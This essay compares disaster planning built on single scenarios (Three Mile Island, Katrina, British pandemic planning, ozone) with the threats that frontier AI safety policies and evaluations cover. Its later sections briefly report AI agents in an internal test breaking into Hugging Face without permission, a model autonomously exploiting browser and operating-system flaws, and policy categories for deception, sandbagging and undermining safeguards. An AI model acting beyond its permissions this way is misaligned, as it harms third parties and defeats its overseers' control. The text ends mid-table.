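In the 1950s American engineers had too few reactor accidents to learn from and no reliable way to calculate how likely a bad one was. They relied instead on "design basis accidents", specific failures that a plant had to withstand (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The best known was the sudden break of one of the largest cooling pipes. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the reactor loses its cooling water, and a large break drains the water fastest. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed.

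Manufacturers therefore installed emergency pumps that started automatically, with spares in case some failed, and put the reactor inside an almost leaktight building. In 1966 specialists realised that molten fuel from the new, larger reactors might break through that building. The commission responded by demanding more reliable emergency cooling and shifting its research from the behaviour of molten fuel to tests of the cooling system. An industry body thought research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

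Small failures received less attention. General Electric, which made reactors, argued in this debate that the official list of accidents overlooked minor mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The company also wanted looser rules for containment buildings, which gave regulators a reason to distrust its argument.

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a major accident. Its leaders expected reassurance. Rasmussen's team traced thousands of ways in which parts and operators could fail, then combined the probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives these estimates for pressurised-water reactors, the more common American type:

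| Diameter of the break | Chance of a break, per reactor per year | Chance of a break that melts the core, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in a million |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million |
| Half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in a million |

The smallest breaks were ten times as common as the largest. When one happened, it was almost as likely as a large break to melt the core (2% against 3%), because the pumps for small breaks were not much more reliable. The smallest breaks therefore accounted for about 70% of the danger from all three sizes, and the largest for about 10%. The study also found that cooling could fail if an operator set the valves wrongly.

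Few people discussed that result. The study's summary compared reactor accidents with meteorite strikes, and critics attacked it for overconfidence. According to a University of Victoria account, the official reviewers thought the study had greatly understated its margins of error, although they praised its method. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, recounts that the commission disowned the summary and told its staff to use such methods cautiously. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

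On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it, much as it would through a small broken pipe. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and cut the flow back. By the time they understood what was happening, about half the core had melted.

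The Kemeny Commission, which President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that faulty equipment had started it and operators' mistakes had made it serious. It also blamed the operators' training, the confusing control room and the regulator. It traced part of the trouble to the preoccupation with large breaks. Those accidents develop so fast that only machines can respond, so engineers had concentrated on the equipment. Small failures develop slowly enough for operators to intervene, and their mistakes can make the failure worse.

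The commission also found a warning from 13 months earlier. Operators at another plant had cut back emergency cooling in similar circumstances, and an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, had urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it had sent none. *Supplemental View*, a statement by Pigford, one of the commissioners, stresses that specialists had analysed and predicted this type of accident before it happened. Pigford argues from this that the accident should not raise new fears about reactors. The same point is also a serious criticism of the industry, because the prediction had not changed what the operators did.

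### Fifteen scenarios and a hurricane

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, American officials rebuilt emergency planning around terrorism. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had spent most of its time on storms and floods, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The department and the White House then wrote fifteen scenarios that state and local agencies should be able to handle. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* includes the scenarios among six basic planning documents, along with a list of 36 capabilities that responders would need.

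*Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* counts twelve deliberate attacks among the fifteen scenarios. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The natural disasters were also severe. In Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016), the influenza pandemic kills 87,000 people, while the anthrax attack kills or injures 13,000.

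The count of twelve attacks to three natural disasters may exaggerate the imbalance, because the planners wanted to expose gaps and American agencies already had long experience of hurricanes. The budget is better evidence. In July 2005 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported that almost three-quarters of the department's grants for firefighters, police and other first responders that year came from programmes explicitly focused on terrorism.

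Planners had considered the risk of a major hurricane in New Orleans. In July 2004, FEMA paid for an exercise in which a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people. Officials used the exercise to draft rescue and shelter plans, but had not finished them when Hurricane Katrina struck a year later.

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. Levees broke, water covered about 80% of New Orleans, and well over a thousand people died. Thousands waited for days at a stadium and a convention centre without enough food or water. More than a million people left their homes, compared with the "450,000 or more evacuees" in the planners' scenario for a nuclear explosion. The government had a procedure for sending help in a catastrophe before states asked for it. Homeland security officials did not use it because they thought it was for events with little or no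 warning, such as a bomb, and forecasters had been tracking this storm for days.

In February 2006 a US House committee published *A Failure of Initiative*, which blamed every level of government. It found that experts had predicted the disaster for years, that FEMA had too few trained staff and that officials had not fully applied the lessons of the Pam exercise. Michael Brown, who had run FEMA, told senators that natural disasters had become the department's "stepchild", though he had lost his job over the response and had an obvious motive for saying so. The focus on terrorism can explain only part of the failure, because weak levees and poor leadership would have cost lives whatever the scenarios contained.

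Congress gave FEMA more independence within the department later that year, but the scenarios changed less. The March 2006 edition, *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), still begins with a nuclear bomb. A later review, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, lists natural hazards first and treats floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and pandemics as separate national threats.

### Britain's plan for influenza

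British officials had strong grounds for ranking pandemic influenza first. The twentieth century had seen three influenza pandemics, so officials estimated a 3% chance of another in any year. Experts across the Western world also advised ranking influenza first. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, Hallett (2024) accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic risk.

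The government's strategy, published in 2011, assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. In a country of 67 million this means

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

British officials planned to cope with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks of a pandemic, not to prevent them, because they thought a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

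The national risk assessment had only one other scenario for a new human disease. It was based on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003, and most editions predicted about 200 deaths in Britain. Only the influenza scenario involved hundreds of thousands of deaths, so planners had none for a different virus on that scale. They expected to trace the contacts of infected people in the small outbreak, so nobody built a system that could do it for a whole country. The assessments repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it, received nothing and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

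The committee that advised on dangerous pathogens in 2013 thought an outbreak like SARS was likely, but warned that beyond this it could suggest "no estimate of likelihood or impact". The scenario's low figure of 200 deaths seems to have hidden that uncertainty.

When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy. On 23 March 2020 it ordered people to stay at home, a measure it had no developed plan for. National output fell by 25% between February and April, partly because of that order, and nobody had assessed the likely damage beforehand.

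Hallett concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic", but the evidence she heard suggests that the plan would have served the country badly even in the influenza pandemic officials wrote it for. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told her that assuming no one could stop the disease was a bigger mistake than preparing for influenza. Hancock had run the strategy for 18 months and stood to gain from blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, partly agreed.

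In 2010 an official review of the response to swine flu had warned that readers might mistake a single worst-case scenario for a prediction. From 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told ministers and officials that the risk register did too little to encourage prevention, so often that he felt he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Hallett also criticised "groupthink" among advisers. She recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios and consider how to prevent each emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences.

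Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the risk assessments, said that her team lacked the staff to study many pandemics and that nobody could plan for everything. This is a fair objection to a long list of detailed plans. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, suggested a less demanding approach: building general capabilities useful in many emergencies. Adding one scenario for a coronavirus pandemic would also have exposed the largest gap.

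### Agreement about ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light. Other scientists tested the idea over the following decade, and many came to accept both the explanation and the need to restrict the gases.

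The political scientist Peter Haas used this group as an example of an epistemic community, which *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, agree on what causes a problem and how to judge evidence, and want their knowledge to serve the same policy aim. Haas thought the standards of evidence distinguished such a community from a lobby, because its members should withdraw from the debate if the facts undermined their explanation, whereas a lobby would carry on.

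The ozone community extended well beyond universities. A UCLouvain chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland, NASA researchers and Richard Benedick, the American diplomat who negotiated the treaty. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, Haas argues that members collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and gained control of some of the channels through which officials made decisions. Their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer, then changed everyone else's options.

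The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They agreed to review the rules at least every four years in light of new science, and in 1990 they decided to phase the gases out.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The scientists' models had predicted only a slow loss around the world, because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. Negotiators also gave too little attention to some of the replacement gases, which turned out to warm the climate strongly. Governments added those gases to the treaty in 2016.

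Neither error ruined the policy. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Scientific panels have regularly assessed the results, although there was no disaster for a public inquiry to investigate. A 2018 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies found that ozone had begun to recover because of the treaty.

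Haas's account may give scientists too much credit. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, emphasises the chemical companies, which first opposed a binding treaty, later supported one, and then competed to sell substitutes. The explanations are compatible, since the science made regulation likely and the substitutes made it affordable. But experts with equally good evidence might achieve much less against an industry that had no substitutes to sell.

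### Hindsight, and preparations that helped

Readers of these cases know how they ended, which can make officials who ignored a warning look more careless than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged that outcome to have been more likely than the others did, and they mostly didn't notice that knowing it had affected their judgment.

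One way to reduce this bias is to use only what people wrote before the disaster. The criticisms hold up fairly well under that test, since Rasmussen's figures for small breaks, the Pam exercise and Walport's advice all predate the events. Hallett rejects the defence that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a related virus, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. This argument is persuasive about the type of virus but less so about the scale, since neither SARS nor MERS had spread widely in Britain.

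Even records that predate a disaster don't show how many other warnings officials were weighing. From 1969, for example, some nuclear specialists warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after an ordinary fault. One thought this could happen every year if the country had 1,000 reactors. General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion, which an official called "nonsense". According to Wellock, the argument lasted 15 years, and no American power reactor has melted down in this way. Regulators in the 1970s had to divide their attention between this warning and the one about small breaks without knowing which would matter first.

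The preparations also had some value. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held and little radiation escaped. The Kemeny Commission thought the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, so equipment designed for a large break could have dealt with the small one that occurred. British officials used a draft law for an influenza pandemic when they wrote the emergency Coronavirus Act of 2020. In Louisiana, the evacuation of people who had cars went fairly well before Katrina arrived.

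### When one scenario helps

A single reference scenario gives many organisations a common problem to work on and lets them check whether their equipment and staff are adequate. Whether these benefits outweigh the neglect of other dangers seems to depend on three conditions.

The first is whether the safeguards also work in disasters that planners did not choose. Cutting CFC production protected the ozone layer over Antarctica as well as elsewhere, so a wrong forecast about where the damage would occur did little harm. Emergency pumps replace lost water whatever the size of the leak. British officials, by contrast, assumed that a country "ready for flu" was "ready for anything", but influenza planning had not given them a way to trace contacts on a large scale.

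Safeguards designed for one kind of disaster may fail in another, even if they are suitable for both. A month before Katrina, the Government Accountability Office found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the homeland security list applied to natural disasters as well as attacks. To use those capabilities in a hurricane, responders still needed enough staff, finished plans and officials who recognised that the hurricane called for them. At Three Mile Island, the cooling system was suitable for a small leak, but the operators had not learned to recognise one.

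Another condition is whether a dissenting analysis reaches someone able to act on it. All three failures had well-informed critics, some of them inside the responsible organisations. Their warnings did not reach the control room, were in unfinished plans, or went to ministers who made few changes. The ozone scientists had allies among the diplomats, so their findings could influence decisions more directly. If the scientists had been wrong, the same connections would have helped their error become law, a danger that Haas's account makes easy to overlook.

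The third is whether anyone seriously re-examines the scenario. British officials revised their risk assessment several times before 2020, but they updated the numbers without asking whether two scenarios were enough. Between 2014 and 2019 they raised the expected deaths from influenza from 750,000 to 820,000, and in 2019 they again expected 200 deaths in the SARS scenario. They never updated the 2011 strategy. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its rules against new measurements, which they can do because scientists measure ozone directly. Planners for rare disasters have no such measurement and have to rely on exercises, near misses and outside critics.

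| Case | Did safeguards suit the actual danger? | Did warnings change practice in time? | Did officials re-examine the scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Mostly, but operators overrode them | No | Yes, in 1975, but with little effect |
| Hurricane Katrina | Partly | Partly | The scenarios were too new to judge |
| COVID-19 in Britain | Partly | Hardly | Only the numbers |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes, at regular intervals |

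### How much four cases can prove

The pattern in the table is neat partly because the sample is so small. If one of four cases is a success and an unrelated condition is present in only one case, the two will still coincide one time in four. An analyst who tries three such conditions, each unrelated to the others, has a 1 − (3/4)³ chance, or about 58%, that at least one will match the success perfectly. The three conditions here also came from reading about these same cases, so the cases can't independently test them.

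The ozone case differs from the others in too many ways to isolate a cause. The damage had already begun, a few companies made most of the gases, and substitutes were available. Nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards, as a terrorist might. Ozone scientists were also trying to stop one known process, while planners in the other cases were choosing an example to represent a class of emergencies.

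Four cases can still disprove a universal claim. Ozone shows that expert agreement on one danger does not always end badly, and COVID-19 in Britain shows that the most likely danger can be a poor guide to other dangers. The cases also show in detail how a reference scenario can mislead people, through a trained habit in a control room or a procedure officials reserve for surprise attacks.

These cases can't show how often this happens. Public inquiries follow disasters, so they are much less likely to have examined the plans of places that prepared for one emergency and then faced exactly that emergency, or none at all. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to start with a list of plans chosen without regard to what happened next.

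## What safety policies cover and what they leave out

Frontier safety policies are also disaster plans, but no catastrophe has tested them, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by what companies wrote. In December 2025, METR listed the threat models in all twelve published policies. The table below counts a danger for a company if it appears in METR's list for that company, even as an example. The companies include Magic, a start-up that makes coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

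| Danger | Policies out of 12 | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 10 or 11 | All but Naver, if Cohere's "malware" counts |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control | 3 or 4 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI, and Magic if self-replication counts |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
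| Discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

The policies name biological weapons and cyberattacks almost equally often, and no other danger appears in more than half of them. But a policy can name a danger without committing the company to much. Magic lists help with biological weapons only as a "potential" concern, and Naver mentions biochemical weapons as one example of misuse. Anthropic is in the cyber row, but the version of its policy that METR compared had no cyber threshold. It listed cyberattacks among the abilities that needed more study, partly because the same abilities might help defenders.

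Cohere's absence from the first row seems to contradict Anthropic, which found biological risk in every published framework it reviewed. Both findings can be right because Anthropic counted mentions, while METR recorded the threat models each policy covers. Anthropic may also have left Cohere out of its review. Cohere built its policy around malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code instead. An earlier edition of the comparison by METR (2025), published that March, noted that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than focusing solely on catastrophe.

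### Changes since the comparison

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy listed in METR's table, and by July it had revised the new one four times. The lower threshold used to cover all CBRN weapons and now covers only chemical and biological ones. The higher threshold used to concern help to "moderately resourced state programs" and now concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic adjusted the higher threshold again in May, to "better track the threat model of concern". A chemical attack could hardly do as much harm as a pandemic, so in practice the higher threshold is now almost entirely about pathogens.

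GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The cyber thresholds of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had the same wording in January 2026 as in METR's comparison, but the rewrite came out later, so this doesn't show how those companies responded to it.

OpenAI was still using the "High" and "Critical" levels of its 2025 framework when it released Astra in September 2026. It had announced a revision a few weeks earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI attributed the revision to what it had learned about cyberattacks and about controlling its own models.

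### How exact the thresholds are

Biology's thresholds aren't the most exact, even if biology has had the most attention. Amazon's threshold applies to a model that would let a non-specialist "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon by giving more help than public research or existing tools could. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift "in reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, which outsiders can't test without knowing the scenarios. Microsoft has four levels and distinguishes people by education, but each of the upper levels depends on whether the help is "meaningful".

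xAI does give a number. It will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions from a biology and chemistry set that xAI developed with SecureBio. Anyone with the questions could check this, but it measures how often the model refuses. It doesn't reveal what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

Some of the most exact thresholds concern dangers other than pathogens. A model meets Magic's cyber threshold if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth or less. It also meets the threshold if it gives a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. One of OpenAI's definitions of "Critical" self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained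 for several months. Money and time are convenient units for measuring what a model can do with software, but nobody has found an equally convenient unit for how much it helps someone make a pathogen.

Safety policies set their weakest thresholds for loss of control. Google DeepMind labels its loss-of-control thresholds "illustrative". One of xAI's release conditions is that a model lies less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

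The safeguards differ in the same way. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High" in any tracked category, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically describe open research directions instead of safeguards.

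### Thresholds that models have reached

| Date | Developer and model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the lower CBRN threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" in biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First model treated as "High" in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" in biology and chemistry, below "High" in self-improvement |
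| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Met the lower chemical and biological threshold, not the higher |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Still below the higher threshold |

Biology triggered safeguards first at both companies. At OpenAI, it led by about seven months before cyber overtook it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% for a model released in August 2025 to 76% for one released that November. The company began to plan as though every new model might reach "High" cyber capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported this in December and noted that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about bioweapons.

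The evidence for Astra's two ratings differs greatly in quality. For biology, OpenAI tested Astra on four sets of questions about laboratory work. It counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, and Astra beat the company's benchmark on three of the sets. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful and accepts that laboratory trials could still change its conclusion, so the "High" rating is a precaution.

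In cybersecurity, the test was very close to the harm itself. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then watched without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a well-protected browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to gain greater control of the machine.

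Irregular, an outside company, was less sure about the best-defended systems. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, while the previous model solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and conditions differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they leave room for argument about the threshold. One version of it requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems.

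The cyber rating also disrupted more of OpenAI's work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that the company had told the administration it would delay the release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The break-in and the evidence about Astra came so close together that the threshold can't explain all of the disruption. Still, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at "Critical", and none of its models has reached that level in biology.

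### Categories added and dropped

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion, which did not fit its criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision for its clearer categories and its attention to models that might evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns about it.

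OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, which also include self-replication, models that deliberately underperform in tests, models that undermine their safeguards, and long-range autonomy. It demoted persuasion further, leaving it out of the research categories too.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's policy covered harmful manipulation and misalignment by the end of 2025, though the company still describes its approaches to both as exploratory. It defines misalignment in terms of a model's potential to undermine human control. Its definition of manipulation covers misuse that could "reasonably result in large scale harm", so the two companies seem to disagree about how much damage manipulation could do, or about how soon a policy should deal with it.

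Law probably also influenced what these policies cover, because the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own policy, but it covers the subject in the framework it later wrote for regulators.

OpenAI did not cite a need to make room for biology as a reason for these changes. At the same time, it narrowed its CBRN category to biology and chemistry, whereas one might expect the biological category to have grown if biology had displaced persuasion.

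The case that biology pushed persuasion out is weak, though it may have had an indirect effect. Someone who defines severe harm with an epidemic in mind is likely to think of thousands of deaths in a short time, which makes persuasion look out of place. But the definition fits an attack on a power grid equally well, and OpenAI kept self-improvement in its policy even though it doesn't kill anyone directly.

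### A cyber report with a biological precedent

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, published its first technical report on how to apply safety policies to a single danger. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers cyberattacks and notes that every member's policy treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum had already issued shorter briefs on biological thresholds and safeguards.

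The Forum finds agreement on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can conduct a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum observes that other fields had settled on comparable thresholds. The first closely resembles the usual biological threshold, which also assumes an untrained attacker and leaves "significant" help undefined.

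That resemblance may be a disadvantage. The Forum concedes that the policies generally don't cover how highly skilled, well-funded hackers might use AI, although such groups "may be most capable of enabling the greatest harm". Amateurs are a natural worry in biology, where people have long feared that a rare skill will spread. In cybersecurity, however, states and criminal organisations already attack networks every day. If companies took their focus on novices from biology, biology has influenced how they define cyber risk without reducing the space they give it. The Forum does not say they did, and people worried about unskilled hackers before language models existed.

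The agreement is also weaker than it looks. The Forum's table of members' thresholds includes Anthropic's description of dangerous cyber operations, but in the policy that description comes from, Anthropic said that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present".

Companies can draw on a record of real attacks when they build threat models for cyber, but they have no comparable record for engineered pandemics. The Forum recommends that they start cyber threat models from real disasters, such as the NotPetya attack of 2017, and from established catalogues of attackers' techniques. They can then check their assumptions against reports of current break-ins.

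### Low marks for the analysis

Grades published by Stelling and colleagues in December 2025 help show how much analysis lies behind these categories. They marked the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best commitments of all twelve companies would have scored 54%.

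| Part of the policy | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The row on identifying risks includes modelling how a danger leads to harm. The marks apply to whole policies, so a company could have modelled pathogens well and still scored badly because it neglected everything else. This is unlikely, because all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which ideally means stating a probability and a level of harm. A company with a good model of biological risk should be able to give at least a rough figure for that risk. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

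Nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place unless the company has stated how much risk it will accept. If a company said it would accept one extra chance in a million per year of an engineered pandemic, it could estimate whether a model that passes its tests stays below that level, even if the estimate were very uncertain. It can't do this if it promises only to prevent "significant" uplift, because that promise doesn't set a level of risk to compare against.

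Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of their scores involve judgement. Companies may also do careful work that they don't publish. Cohere probably came last partly because its policy addresses discrimination and insecure code, while the standard concerns catastrophic risk. But Anthropic, which has perhaps written more about biological risk than any other developer, got barely a third of the marks, so the prominence of biological risk has not led to thorough risk management.

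### Which gaps biology explains

One way to look for crowding out is to ask which gaps would remain if every company removed biological weapons from its policy. Crowding out would not explain those gaps.

Discrimination, fraud and emotional dependence would still mostly be left out, because the policies cover severe harm and these harms usually reach people one at a time. California's legal definition sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 51 people with a model's expert help would meet it, but 60 separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to would not, because they were not a single incident. Concentration of power and the gradual loss of human influence fall outside the definition for the same reason.

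NVIDIA's policy lists biological weapons, manipulation and discrimination, so including pathogens doesn't prevent a company from listing other risks. Cohere's policy has no biological category, and it also leaves out manipulation and loss of control. It is the only one of the twelve policies without a biological category, and one example isn't enough to tell whether companies that leave out biology cover other dangers better.

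Loss of control is a harder case. OpenAI's research categories include long-range autonomy, where a model carries out something like a cyberattack without human direction. Something close to this happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Because long-range autonomy was only a research category, it had no threshold and triggered no safeguards of its own. OpenAI uses these categories for abilities it can't yet measure rigorously and for ones that might weaken existing safeguards, and neither reason has to do with pathogens.

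OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but they did not protect Hugging Face because the agents were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI had put much of its effort into stopping malicious customers. The engineered-pathogen scenario encourages that focus because it always assumes a malicious user, but the usual picture of a cyberattack does the same, which makes it hard to blame biology in particular. For Astra, OpenAI now plans for both a malicious user and a model that acts without permission.

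The focus on biology more convincingly explains gaps within the weapons category. Anthropic set its higher threshold at a scale that hardly any chemical weapon could reach, and OpenAI uses biological tests to indicate chemical risk. If pathogens were not in the same category, both companies would need a separate way to decide when a model's chemistry abilities had become dangerous. OpenAI's reasons for demoting nuclear weapons, however, had nothing to do with biology.

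xAI's policy contains the most direct sign that one danger had to wait for another. The company is still looking for steps in a cyberattack that it could reliably block, "similar to those we have identified for chemical and biological weapons", and until it finds them it relies on its basic refusal policy. Biology evidently went first. But xAI also cites outside tests in which its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, so it may simply have started with the danger that looked closer. It would count as crowding out only if the people who worked on biology would otherwise have worked on cyber, and xAI's policy does not discuss how it assigns its staff.

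## Whether other threats lose out in the tests actually run

A company can list a danger in its policy and hardly test for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the tests for dangerous abilities that nine companies described, each for one leading model. Two earlier tables from the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, cover seven companies in mid-2025 and eight in late 2025. The counts below include a company if the institute found any test for the danger, even one the company barely described.

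| Danger | Mid-2025, of 7 | Late 2025, of 8 | Mid-2026, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cyberattack | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Automated AI research | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Deception and misalignment | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | No row | No row | 2, or 3 with xAI |

Tests for cyberattack match those for biology in every edition, and tests for misalignment had caught up by 2026. The widest gap is between companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral described no tests for any of these dangers in 2026, so companies that skip loss of control mostly skip biology too. If biology tests were displacing others, we would expect some companies to test for biology and little else. xAI comes closest because it reported nothing on automated research, but it does test for hacking and deception.

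Manipulation gets much less attention. In a study with human participants, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed people's beliefs more effectively than a comparison without AI, with an odds ratio of up to 3.6. The result matched the previous model's and fell short of the company's alert level. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on two scenarios, discouraging voters and political polarisation, and concluded that a person would still have to direct most of the work. OpenAI and Meta described no manipulation tests. None of the tables has a row for concentration of power.

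One of the index's seven reviewers criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of explanation of how companies choose risks. The reviewer thought the usual focus was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The index describes wrongful-death lawsuits against chatbot makers, so the complaint is fair, but it applies to the whole list of severe risks, not to biology in particular.

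### Pages in a system card

The number of pages a developer gives each danger is a rough sign of effort. The Future of Life Institute cites page ranges for most of the cards it reviews. The next table counts every page in those ranges, including pages where one topic ends and another begins.

| System card | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
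| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, early 2026 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 16 | 7 | 13 | 30 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 65 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7, early 2026 | 11 | 5 | 19 | Not stated |

Measured by length, biology has not dominated OpenAI's or Anthropic's system cards. When OpenAI first applied its strongest safeguards to biology in 2025, the card's biology section was shorter than its sections on cyberattack and AI research. In Anthropic's cards, misalignment took up nearly twice as many pages as biology in May 2025 and more than five times as many that September.

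However, page counts probably understate the work on biology. Charts and sample transcripts take up a lot of space, and developers have a reason not to publish biological details. OpenAI, for example, tests its safeguards against three detailed attack scenarios, which it shows only to selected outsiders.

### Tests on three OpenAI models

Counting tests avoids some of these problems. The figures below count only once each named test that has its own result, and they leave out work by outside evaluators. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 come from the Future of Life Institute's summaries, which may merge or omit some tests. The figures for Astra come from OpenAI's system card.

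| Danger | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 5 | 7 | 10 |
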